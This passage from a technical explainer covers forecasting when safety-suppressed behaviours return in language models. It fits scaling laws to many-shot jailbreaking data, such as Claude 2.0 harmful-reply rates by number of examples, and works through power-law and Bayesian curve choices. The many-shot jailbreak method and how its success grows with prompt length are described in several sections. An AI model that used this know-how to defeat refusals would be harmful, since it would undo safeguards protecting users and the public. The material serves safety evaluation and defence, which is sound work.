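# Predicting when a suppressed behaviour returns in a language model, using fitted scaling laws

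## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

Developers of large language models train them to avoid certain behaviours, such as explaining how to make a weapon. This training makes the behaviour much less likely but usually doesn't reduce its probability to zero. The behaviour can return when a prompt contains enough examples of it, or when people ask so many times that even a very unlikely response eventually occurs. Researchers have tried to predict when this happens by measuring the behaviour in small tests, fitting a curve to the measurements, and extending the curve beyond the sizes they tested.

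Suppose an evaluator puts 16 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests in front of a new request, and the model still refuses. The evaluator also sends a single request 500 times and gets 500 refusals. The evaluator now wants to know how many examples or attempts it will take before the model complies, and whether they can find out without running the full test.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Testing can therefore miss rare failures, which a developer with a good forecast could fix before release. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, want forecasts for long prompts, partly to decide how much training is needed to keep a behaviour from returning.

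### How training suppresses a behaviour

A *suppressed behaviour* is something a model can do but its developer trained it not to do. The ability usually comes from pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. That text includes insults and instructions for crimes, and a model that predicts such text well can also write it.

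*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on examples of the output the developer wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT as the first step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training adjusted the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more likely. Later steps used human rankings of the model's answers. An *instruction-tuned model* is one that has been through training of this kind, so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them.

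SFT lowers the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of the wanted answers, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives them. An answer with probability 37% has an NLL of 1, and one with probability 1.8% has an NLL of 4. When the wanted answer is a refusal, SFT makes the harmful answer less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers have to sum to one.

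*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the harmful answer as well. Each training item consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. A frozen copy of the model from before the training serves as a reference. Write $\Delta_w$ for the rise in the log-probability of the preferred answer since that copy, and $\Delta_l$ for the rise in the log-probability of the rejected one (a fall counts as negative). Training changes the model so as to minimise

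$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w-\Delta_l\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference. The bracket compares how much more likely the preferred and rejected answers have each become. Each update pushes the preferred answer's likelihood up and the rejected answer's down, with a bigger push on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall while both answers become less likely.

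On the evidence so far, both methods mostly leave the ability in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small early model, less toxic and then examined its internals. They found that the model had kept its abilities from pretraining but learned to bypass them, and that a simple intervention restored the toxic output. How the bypass works is less settled. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studies four models and finds that damping a few "toxic neurons" explains only part of the effect.

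More recently, in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, then used SFT to stop it. SFT cut the share of correct answers that a hint could flip from 70.3% to 5.9%. Further fine-tuning often revived behaviours that SFT had suppressed. But when they retrained the smaller Qwen3-4B heavily on the cheating data, SFT held up better than the method they had designed for durability. All of this revival came from changing the weights again, so it is only indirect evidence about whether prompts can revive a behaviour.

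Examples in a prompt have much less to bring back in a model that never acquired the ability than in one where it was suppressed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. These models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 training steps.

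### How examples in a prompt undo it

*In-context learning* is learning a task from the prompt alone, with the weights fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied it in GPT-3. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples before a new question, as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token context window (the text it can take in at once). They called their plots of performance against the number of examples "in-context learning curves", and the curves rose more steeply for larger models. For a suppressed behaviour, the vertical axis is the probability of the behaviour, and each worked question and answer before the real question is one *in-context example*, or shot.

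Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). This made room for many-shot jailbreaking, which overcomes a model's refusals by filling the prompt with examples of compliance.

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour even though its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. Given a series of English sentences with French translations, the model would infer that the task is translation. Given a series of harmful requests with helpful answers, it would infer a kind of text in which the next harmful request also gets a helpful answer.

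Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theory of suppression. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. Training can shrink the weight of the ill-behaved component, but every ill-behaved sentence in the prompt shifts weight back to it. In a simplified form, with $p(n)$ for the probability of the behaviour after $n$ examples,

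$$\log\frac{p(n)}{1-p(n)}=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+d\,n.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour, which is zero when the behaviour and its alternative are equally likely. The *prior* $\rho$ is the weight the model gives the behaviour before any examples, and $d$ is the *evidence per example*. The *crossover point* is the number of examples that brings the log-odds to zero. With a prior of one in a thousand and $d=0.25$, the crossover point is 28 examples. If the developer makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, so that the prior is one in a million, the crossover point rises only to 56, because it grows with the logarithm of $1/\rho$.

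Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2 13B chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, and got a crossover after about three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour changed. They couldn't extract the two components from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to misbehave as the ill-behaved component. They also found that the evidence per sentence was about five times larger in the instruction-tuned model than in its pretrained version, and they conjecture that this pattern holds generally. If it does, the same training that lowers the prior also makes each sentence stronger evidence, and a forecaster can't infer the crossover point from the prior alone.

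### What a scaling law is

A *scaling law* is a formula with a few fitted parameters that relates a measured quantity to the size of something. Researchers first used such laws for language models to relate prediction error to the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The size can just as well be the number of examples in a prompt, or the number of attempts. The most common form is a power law with a floor:

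$$L(n)=E+A\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

$L$ is the measured quantity, such as the NLL of the harmful answer. $E$ is the level the curve never goes below, $A$ sets how far above $E$ it starts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls.

Suppose the harmful answer has an NLL of 4 (a probability of 1.8%) after one example and an NLL of 2 (13.5%) after 16 examples. With no floor, the first measurement gives $A=4$ and the second gives $\alpha=0.25$, since $16^{0.25}=2$. The formula then predicts an NLL of $4/256^{0.25}=1$ at 256 examples, a probability of 37%. If the model chooses between only two answers, the crossover point is at 50%, which the formula predicts will occur at about 1,100 examples.

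Other formulas also pass through the same two measurements, so we can't determine from them alone where the crossover is, or whether there is one. Under a power law with a floor of $E=1$, the probability never rises above 37%, so there is no crossover. The log-odds formula from the mixture theory puts the crossover at 29.

### Four tests of a fitted curve

"The curve fits well" can mean several things, and the difference matters a great deal when someone wants to rely on a forecast.

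- *In-sample fit* is agreement between the curve and the same data that went into fitting it.
- *Held-out prediction* covers conditions that the evaluator left out of the fit but that lie within the range already measured.
- *Extrapolation* goes beyond that range, to more examples or more attempts.
- *Transfer* is prediction for one model from parameters or relations fitted on other models.

Suppose the imaginary model above follows the log-odds formula. The evaluator doesn't know this and has chosen the power law with no floor.

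| Test | Condition | Power law predicts | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | 1 and 16 examples | 1.8% and 13.5% | 1.8% and 13.5% |
| Held-out prediction | 4 examples | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Extrapolation | 64 examples | 24% | 99% |
| Transfer | 16 examples, a second model with more safety training | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The formula fits the two in-sample points perfectly, but that is no evidence for it, because two free parameters can always match two points. The held-out error is only three percentage points, which an evaluator might well attribute to noise. At 64 examples, however, the same wrong formula makes near-certain failure look like a one-in-four chance.

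More data narrows the choice of curve but doesn't settle it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic data set on which two power laws both came within 1% of the best possible fit. When extended to 300 times the measured range, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a given error. On four real data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's choice disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Those data concern training runs rather than suppressed behaviours, but the formula is the same power law with a floor, so I see no reason to expect fits to prompt data to avoid this ambiguity.

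Much of the difficulty in forecasting comes from the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same law to independent samples of small training runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely.

Arora and colleagues use "interpolation" for in-sample fit, meaning that they fit each formula to all of their data and score it on the same data. A reader who takes this for held-out prediction will overrate the result. In their much harder extrapolation test, they fit the first 5% of the points on each curve and predict the other 95%. Lourie and colleagues split their data by model size, fitting on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validating on 67 to 134 million and testing on 268 million. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets the standard that a law should predict held-out runs "at the scale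 where decisions will actually be made". Outsiders often can't check whether a law meets this standard. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, found analysis code for only 19 of 42 papers.

### What the full test costs

Evaluators need a forecast only when they can't easily run the full test. Long prompts and large models are two obstacles. Arora and colleagues built 50 prompts for each pairing of seven instruction-tuned models with six data sets, 2,100 in total, and each prompt was long enough to fill the model's context window. The largest model had 405 billion parameters, and many evaluators lack the hardware to run a model that size.

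If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Jones and colleagues avoid most of these attempts by computing the probability the model assigns to a specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. But the probability of one exact wording may be a poor guide to the probability of a useful harmful answer in any wording. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and a company that sells access to a model may return only text.

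A person or an automatic check also has to judge each sampled answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. Automatic checks are far cheaper and cruder. For example, one that Jones and colleagues used looks for a keyword anywhere in the answer.

Small models can avoid several of these problems if their results transfer to larger models. Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million, if the training data grows in proportion to the model. They also found that small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

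## Measuring how a behaviour returns as examples are added

### Anthropic's 2024 experiment

Researchers had already tried to overcome refusals with a handful of in-context examples. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extended the test to hundreds. They put increasing numbers of harmful question-and-answer pairs before a new question, then measured how often the model gave a harmful reply and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of one particular harmful answer. The longest prompts for the most dangerous requests contained 205 examples, or about 70,000 tokens.

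The team tested Anthropic's own Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, although most experiments used only Claude 2.0. One test set contained requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation. Another had yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. The third had harmless questions, and the suppressed behaviour was insulting the user.

On the dangerous requests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies at these rates:

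| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Insults came back much sooner than harmful replies to the dangerous requests. They passed 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256, while 27% to 61% of replies to the dangerous requests were still harmless at 205 examples. Anthropic's summary, that the attack fails completely with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, slightly oversimplifies these results.

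The average NLL followed a simpler pattern, falling on every test set as a power law in the number of examples, with the formula $E+A\,n^{-\alpha}$ from the previous section. If the floor $E$ is zero, this curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The curves for all five models became straight only once there were enough examples, so an evaluator who fits just the first few points may get the wrong slope.

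The researchers found similar power laws on six benchmarks unrelated to safety, including trivia, using the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0. They take this as evidence that the behaviour returns through ordinary in-context learning. If so, its return may be hard to block without also making the model worse at learning harmless tasks from a prompt.

They also derived a power law from a toy model, in which one component averages a signal from each example and passes the result to the final question. The random error in an average of $n$ signals shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaged over many prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the remaining effect on the success rate shrinks like $1/n$. The toy model therefore gives $\alpha=1$ for every language model and task. The measured exponents vary with model size, so the toy model at best explains the general shape.

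### Measurements on newer models

All five models are now several generations old. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 48 examples. Even within a single model, a curve for one behaviour is a poor guide to another. Two AI judges marked 2% of Llama's replies on an insult test as inappropriate with no examples, 42% with 4 and 96–97% with 48. On one set of harmful requests, the figures were 5–8%, 4–7% and 44–46% for the same numbers of examples.

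Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, found that several models that take both images and text gave harmful replies more often as the number of harmful examples grew. They describe the rise with the log-odds formula instead of a power law. To support this, they grouped the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts and found that two groups described the data better than one, three or four. This fits the idea of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, but the groups might only reflect differences between the prompts.

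Many-shot jailbreaking also still works on some models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports a defence that substantially lowers its success rate on open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and on models available only through a programming interface (API).

### Why a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump

An answer with an NLL of $L$ has probability $e^{-L}$. Suppose the harmful answer to a yes/no question has an NLL of $8\,n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so the NLL halves each time $n$ quadruples.

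| Examples | NLL | Probability | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | Safe |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | Safe |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | Safe |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | Safe |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | Harmful |

The first halving of the NLL adds less than two percentage points to the success rate, and the third adds 23. An evaluator who samples 50 replies at each length should expect no harmful replies with 1 example, about one with 4, and 18 with 64. The behaviour would seem to return suddenly, even though the NLL halved at every step.

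The jump is even sharper under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely next token. On this question, the greedy success rate is 0% up to about 133 examples and 100% after that. Ackerman and Panickssery generated their replies this way. Averaging over many questions smooths the jump, because it happens at different numbers of examples for different questions.

The main reason to forecast from negative log-likelihood (NLL) is that the NLL of a harmful answer can fall measurably even while every sampled reply is a refusal. In Anthropic's tests of dangerous requests, the success rate never exceeded 1.2% with 8 or fewer examples, which is too little signal to fit a curve to.

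To predict a success rate, an evaluator should convert each question's NLL to a probability and then average the probabilities. Converting the average NLL instead can underestimate the rate. For example, if the harmful answer has a probability of 90% on half of the questions and 1% on the other half, the behaviour occurs 45.5% of the time. But the average NLL is 2.36, which converts to only 9.5%.

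### Does training change the intercept or the slope?

With no floor, taking logarithms of the power law gives

$$\log L(n)=\log A-\alpha\log n.$$

The *intercept*, $\log A$, sets how unlikely the behaviour is after one example. The *slope*, whose size is the exponent $\alpha$, sets how fast further examples bring it back. If a model chooses between two answers, the crossover point is where the NLL equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69:

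$$n^*=\left(\frac{A}{\log 2}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Anthropic measured the curve at several points during SFT and during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Both raised the intercept without reducing the exponent or noticeably shifting the floor. On the insult test, the plotted NLLs range from roughly 100 to 120 during SFT and from 100 to 160 during RL.

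The researchers then trained directly against the attack, using prompts with up to 10 examples followed by harmless replies. They ran SFT on about 1.07 billion tokens and, separately, RL on a smaller Claude model. The intercept again rose and the exponent stayed about the same. But they tested the SFT model on prompts with at most 30 examples, so their conclusion that such training fails when prompts are long enough is an extrapolation.

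The previous section's imaginary model had $A=4$ and $\alpha=0.25$, which put the crossover at about 1,100 examples. Doubling $A$ moves it to about 17,700. Halving $\alpha$ instead moves it to about 1.2 million, and if $\alpha$ were zero the model would never cross over. So if training only raises the intercept, the behaviour needs more examples to return, but a long enough prompt still brings it back. To prevent the behaviour at every length, training has to flatten the slope completely or raise the floor above the crossover level.

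Delaying the behaviour's return may be enough in practice if the prompt needed to restore it is too long for the model's context window. Anthropic's longest prompts used about 340 tokens per example, so 1,100 examples would take roughly 380,000 tokens and 17,700 would take 6 million. A million-token context window would fit the first prompt but not the second. This protection would weaken if the developer enlarged the window, or if an attacker combined the examples with another method that lowers the intercept, as the Anthropic team did.

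The length of the delay also depends on the formula. Doubling the imaginary model's NLL at one example multiplies the crossover by 16 under the power law. Under the log-odds formula fitted to the same two points, the crossover only moves from 29 examples to about 57. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a safety margin from a higher intercept without good evidence for the shape of the curve.

Training may not always leave the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained the attack in varied formats. They think the varied formats explain why their result differs from Anthropic's. Their model is much smaller than Claude 2.0 and they tested at most 48 examples, so it's unclear whether the slope would stay flat with a larger model or a longer prompt.

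### Larger models learn faster

Anthropic also fitted curves to five model sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with RL. The larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. The paper plots the curves but doesn't list their exponents, so other forecasters can't reuse them.

If this pattern holds, an evaluator who uses a small model's exponent for a larger model will predict that the behaviour returns later than it does. With $A=4$, the crossover is at 1,100 examples for an exponent of 0.25 and at 150 for an exponent of 0.35.

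The pattern doesn't seem to hold for every task. In an appendix, the team fits a formula to older models with up to 52 billion parameters, assuming that model size changes the floor but not the exponent. The formula fitted well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on the maths problems of GSM8K, but not on the psychopathy questions.

### Choosing what to score

The outcome that takes the least compute to measure is the probability of one harmful answer written in advance. A single pass through a prompt with 100 examples gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each of the 100 answers, conditional on the examples before it. This is enough to plot the whole curve of NLL against the number of examples. Anthropic had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because these probabilities weren't available for them.

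The NLL of a fixed answer converts directly into a success rate for a yes/no question, but not for a long answer. The NLLs that Anthropic plotted for dangerous requests are mostly between 400 and 560, because they sum over every token. No one will ever sample an answer with a probability of $e^{-500}$, yet at 64 examples between 14% and 37% of Claude 2.0's replies were harmful, with different wording from the fixed answer.

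This can make a forecast far too reassuring. Suppose the NLL falls from 500 to 450 between 1 and 64 examples, roughly the scale of those plots. A power law through these two points reaches 0.69 only after more than $10^{100}$ examples. The crossover calculated from this fit is meaningless, though the slope may still be useful for comparing two versions of a model.

Ackerman and Panickssery divide the NLL by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths comparable but doesn't give the probability that the model complies.

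Training can also change the model's wording. Anthropic found that the NLL of its prewritten harmless answers also rose during RL, probably because the model had become less likely to use that wording. The same change could account for some of the rise in the NLL of harmful answers. If so, part of the increase in the intercept comes from a change of style, and a forecast based on it will overstate how far training has suppressed the behaviour.

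An evaluator can instead score only the first few words of a compliant reply. This avoids the very large NLLs of long answers and focuses on the point where compliant replies and refusals usually diverge. Arora and colleagues use a related method, recording the probability of only the relevant part of each response. But a model can start out agreeably and then refuse, which makes the forecast of compliance too high, or comply after a different opening, which makes it too low. The balance between these errors may shift as examples are added, because the model also copies the examples' style. The measured slope will then partly reflect how quickly the model picks up the phrase.

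The evaluator can generate full replies and have a person or another model judge whether they show the behaviour. This measure comes closest to what the evaluator cares about, and it works without access to the model's probabilities. But it gives almost no signal while the behaviour is rare, so the evaluator has to test close to the point they wanted to predict.

Judges make mistakes too. The classifier that Anthropic used, a prompted Claude 2.0, was right on 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled replies. An error rate of 2% matters little when 60% of replies are harmful. If the true rate were 0.1%, false alarms at that rate would make it look about twenty times higher and flatten the start of the curve. (The measured rates of zero at few examples suggest that false alarms were much rarer than this.)

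Judges can differ widely on the same replies. In one condition of Ackerman and Panickssery's insult test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked 73% of the replies as inappropriate, while GPT-4 marked 54%. When Anthropic repeated its experiment on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4 judged 31% of attempts with 128 examples successful. On a separate set of 200,000 replies, GPT-4 agreed with the benchmark's own labels 91% of the time, and those labels gave a harmful rate about five percentage points higher than GPT-4's. A forecast of a judged success rate is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the judge.

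An evaluator can combine the two kinds of measurement by using judged replies to find the NLL at which compliance begins, then extrapolating the NLL to that level. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that compliance began at an NLL of about 1.0 per token on one set of harmful requests. They projected that their fine-tuned model would reach that level at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. The confidence interval on the slope gives a range of roughly 240 to 480 examples, without counting any error in the threshold. They didn't run prompts that long, so the projection's accuracy is unknown.

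### How many prompts to average

Arora and colleagues averaged over 50 prompts for each model and data set, and Ackerman and Panickssery averaged over 100. Anthropic reports drawing 512 questions from each category of dangerous request, but every success rate in its table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 prompts per entry.

These numbers matter most for judged replies. If none of 50 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be almost 6%, and if none of 256 is, it could be 1.2%. NLL measurements give more information per prompt, but a small error in the exponent still causes a large error in the forecast. In the example with $A=4$ and $\alpha=0.25$, changing the exponent to 0.27 would move the crossover from 1,100 examples to about 660, and changing it to 0.23 would move it to about 2,000.

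Anthropic gives no error bars. Its researchers argue that, with a fixed budget, showing the same trend on several data sets is more valuable than measuring it precisely on one. That is reasonable for showing that a trend exists, but forecasting a crossover requires knowing how uncertain the exponent is.

The team also reused much of the same material at every prompt length, including the final questions when they measured success rates. This makes it easier to see the effect of adding examples, but a sample with unusually easy questions shifts the whole curve. The points therefore lie close to a smooth line even when there are few questions, and their scatter understates the uncertainty. Refitting the curve to many random resamples of the questions would give a more realistic range.

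More prompts won't correct for a bad choice of examples. When the final question was about deception, Anthropic found that examples from only the discrimination category didn't work, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. An evaluator who used only the discrimination examples would measure a nearly flat curve and wrongly forecast that the behaviour won't return.

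### When the model degrades in long prompts

Arora and colleagues found that many models get worse near the end of their context window, so they fitted their curves only to data from the first 90% of it. Including the last 10% can badly distort a forecast, because the longest prompts have the most influence on the extrapolated curve.

In the yes/no example above, the NLL was 1 at 64 examples and should be 0.5 at 256. Suppose it is 0.8 instead because the model fails to use all of its prompt. Extending the line through these two points predicts a harmful answer 53% of the time at 1,024 examples, while the true curve gives 78%. A fit with a floor might also wrongly show the behaviour levelling off. In either case, the evaluator would mistake the model's poor use of its prompt for resistance to the examples.

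Leaving out the last 10% avoids this, but the curve then describes a model that keeps working normally at any length. That is probably the right thing to predict for a successor with a longer context window. For the current model, the forecast may be too high near the end of the window, because the model's failures there could also make it less able to give a harmful answer.

The 90% cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since degradation may start earlier in some models than in others. An evaluator can check for degradation by running a harmless task at the same prompt lengths and by refitting the curve with an 80% cutoff. If refitting moves the predicted crossover a lot, the forecast depends mainly on the choice of cutoff.

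## Choosing a formula for the curve

To predict a behaviour at 500 examples from measurements at up to 50, an evaluator needs a formula for the rest of the curve. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas. Three describe the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and are based mainly on the shape of measured curves. The fourth follows from Bayes' theorem and gives the probability of the behaviour directly.

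### The four formulas

In the table, $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ the NLL and $p$ the probability of the behaviour.

| Formula | Equation | With no examples | With very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | $L=E+A\,n^{-\alpha}$ | $L\to\infty$, so $p\to 0$ | $L\to E$ |
| Bounded power law | $L=E+A\,(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}$ | $L=E+A$ | $L\to E$ |
| Logistic in $\log n$ | $L=E+\dfrac{A}{1+(n/n_c)^{\alpha}}$ | $L=E+A$ | $L\to E$ |
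| Bayesian law (two tasks) | $p=\dfrac{\rho_+P_+^{Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn}}$ | $p=\rho_+P_++\rho_-P_-$ | $p\to P_+$ |

Anthropic fitted the power law to its many-shot data. The formula's weakness is that the predicted NLL goes to infinity as $n$ approaches zero. It therefore predicts zero probability for the behaviour without examples, and the evaluator has to start the fit at one example.

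Anthropic also proposed the bounded power law, in an appendix and without a theoretical argument. The extra parameter $n_c$ is roughly the number of examples at which the curve bends. Well below $n_c$ the NLL is almost flat, and well above it the formula approaches an ordinary power law. This matches Anthropic's measurements, which became straight on logarithmic axes only after enough examples.

Arora and colleagues added the third formula because the logistic function is the textbook example of a curve that levels off at both ends. They apply it to $\log n$, and $n_c$ is then the number of examples at which half of the fall in NLL has happened. The result is very close to the bounded power law. The two are identical when $\alpha=1$ and otherwise differ only in whether the exponent covers the 1 in the denominator. (Their summary table prints the logistic exponent with a minus sign, which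 would make the NLL rise as examples are added. The formula they implemented has the sign given here.)

In the first three formulas the floor caps the probability at $e^{-E}$, which is the job $P_+$ does in the Bayesian law.

Arora and colleagues argue that formulas which level off at both ends fit real models better than a plain power law does. They conclude that Anthropic's toy model of in-context learning, which predicts only a plain power law, can't describe how real models learn in context. Their evidence is thin, because most of the differences in fit on real models weren't statistically significant.

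### Deriving the Bayesian law

Suppose a language model treats every document as generated by one of $M$ tasks, $T_1,\dots,T_M$. For a suppressed behaviour, one task might be "an assistant that complies" and another "an assistant that refuses". Before processing any text, the model assigns task $m$ a prior probability $\rho_m$, and the priors sum to one. Each task assigns a probability to every possible example.

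After the model has read a document $D$, Bayes' theorem gives the new weight, or posterior, of each task:

$$p(T_m\mid D)=\frac{\rho_m\,p(D\mid T_m)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\,p(D\mid T_j)}.$$

If the examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in the document are independent once the task is given, the probability of the whole document is a product:

$$p(D\mid T_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid T_m).$$

Now assume that all $n$ examples are identical, and write $P_m$ for the probability that task $m$ gives to this one example. The product becomes $P_m^{\,n}$, and the posterior becomes

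$$p(T_m\mid D)=\frac{\rho_m P_m^{\,n}}{\sum_j \rho_j P_j^{\,n}}.$$

To predict the next example, the model averages the predictions of the tasks, weighting each by its posterior:

$$p(n)=\sum_m P_m\,p(T_m\mid D)=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}.$$

This is the basic law, and an example with two tasks shows how it behaves. A harmful answer has probability $P_+ = 0.9$ under the complying task and $P_- = 0.1$ under the refusing task. The complying task has a prior of one in a thousand, so its odds start at 1 to 999, and each harmful example multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds are 729 to 999 after three examples and 6.6 to 1 after four. The behaviour would therefore return after about four examples, whereas Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds on dangerous requests.

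Arora and colleagues deal with this by replacing $n$ with $Kn$ in the posterior, where $K$ is a fitted *efficiency coefficient*. The extra $+1$ in the numerator stays because it belongs to the prediction, not the evidence. They justify $K$ by arguing that models read token by token and that some examples are more informative than others. With $K=0.05$, 20 examples produce one full Bayesian update. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fitted values lay between 0.026 and 0.22 on five data sets and reached 1.5 on the sixth, a test of logical reasoning.

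The last step cuts the number of parameters. With $M$ tasks, the law needs $M$ priors, $K$, and $M^2$ probabilities, one for each pairing of a task with the source of an example. But at the far end of each curve, an evaluator observes only the probability each task gives its own examples, so a fit can set the other $M^2-M$ values to almost anything. Arora and colleagues therefore *tie* these values, giving each task one probability for its own examples and one shared probability for examples from any other task. For the five tasks in their synthetic data, this reduces the count from 31 to 16, about the same as the power law's 15.

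### What each assumption costs

The derivation assumes a fixed list of tasks, so examples can only change how much weight each task gets among those the model already knows how to do. If the model also picks up the examples' style or copies phrases from them, the law has no parameter for that effect, and the fitted value of $K$ or $P_+$ will absorb it.

If the examples are independent, their order has no effect, a near-duplicate counts as much as a fresh example, and the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, $n$. If later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, the behaviour will return later than the law predicts.

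Treating all examples as identical distorts the strength of the evidence, because it replaces a varied set with a single average. Suppose the refusing task gives half of the examples a probability of 1% and the other half 19%. The average is still 10%, but the average evidence per example is 3.0 in log-odds, compared with 2.2 if every example had a probability of 10%. $K$ can compensate for the difference, but its value then depends partly on how varied the examples are, so an evaluator who changes the examples can't assume that the old $K$ still holds.

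$K$ is the least Bayesian part of the law. The theory does not predict its value, and once it differs from one, the formula is no longer Bayes' theorem applied to $n$ examples. $K$ makes the law usable on real models, but it is a free parameter that scales the horizontal axis.

Tying assumes that all foreign examples are equally unlikely under a given task, which is probably wrong for real behaviours. A model that has learned to write insults, for example, will presumably give threats a higher probability than recipes. But tying made extrapolation more accurate in Arora and colleagues' test. On synthetic data, the untied law fitted about as well as any formula in-sample, with a typical error of 2.7% of the mean probability, compared with 2.8% for the tied version. In the extrapolation from the first 5% of each curve, the untied law's error rose to 18%, the worst of all the formulas they tried,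 while the tied version's was 4.9%.

The two-task law in the table pools all the alternatives into one task, which is exact only if every alternative gives the examples the same probability. Otherwise, the alternative that gives them the highest probability gains weight over the others, and the evidence per example shrinks as the prompt grows.

### What early measurements can't determine

The two-task law becomes easier to read if it is split into the two predictions and the weight on each:

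$$p(n)=P_-+(P_+-P_-)\,w(n),$$

$$w(n)=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}+Kn\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right).$$

Here $w$ is the posterior weight of the complying task and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability of the behaviour starts near $P_-$, rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at $P_+$. The evidence per example is $d=K\ln(P_+/P_-)$, as in the log-odds formula from the mixture theory. Unlike in that formula, the log-odds of the task rise linearly, while the probability of the behaviour can level off below 1.

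The Bayesian law is an S-curve in $n$ itself, which makes it much more abrupt than the logistic formula for the NLL. With $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.1$ and $K=0.05$, the weight $w$ goes from 10% to 90% in 40 examples. With $\alpha=1$, the number of examples must increase 81-fold for the logistic formula to cover the same share of its fall. The choice of formula therefore partly determines whether the predicted return is sudden or slow.

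While the behaviour is still rare, $w$ is small and the law simplifies to

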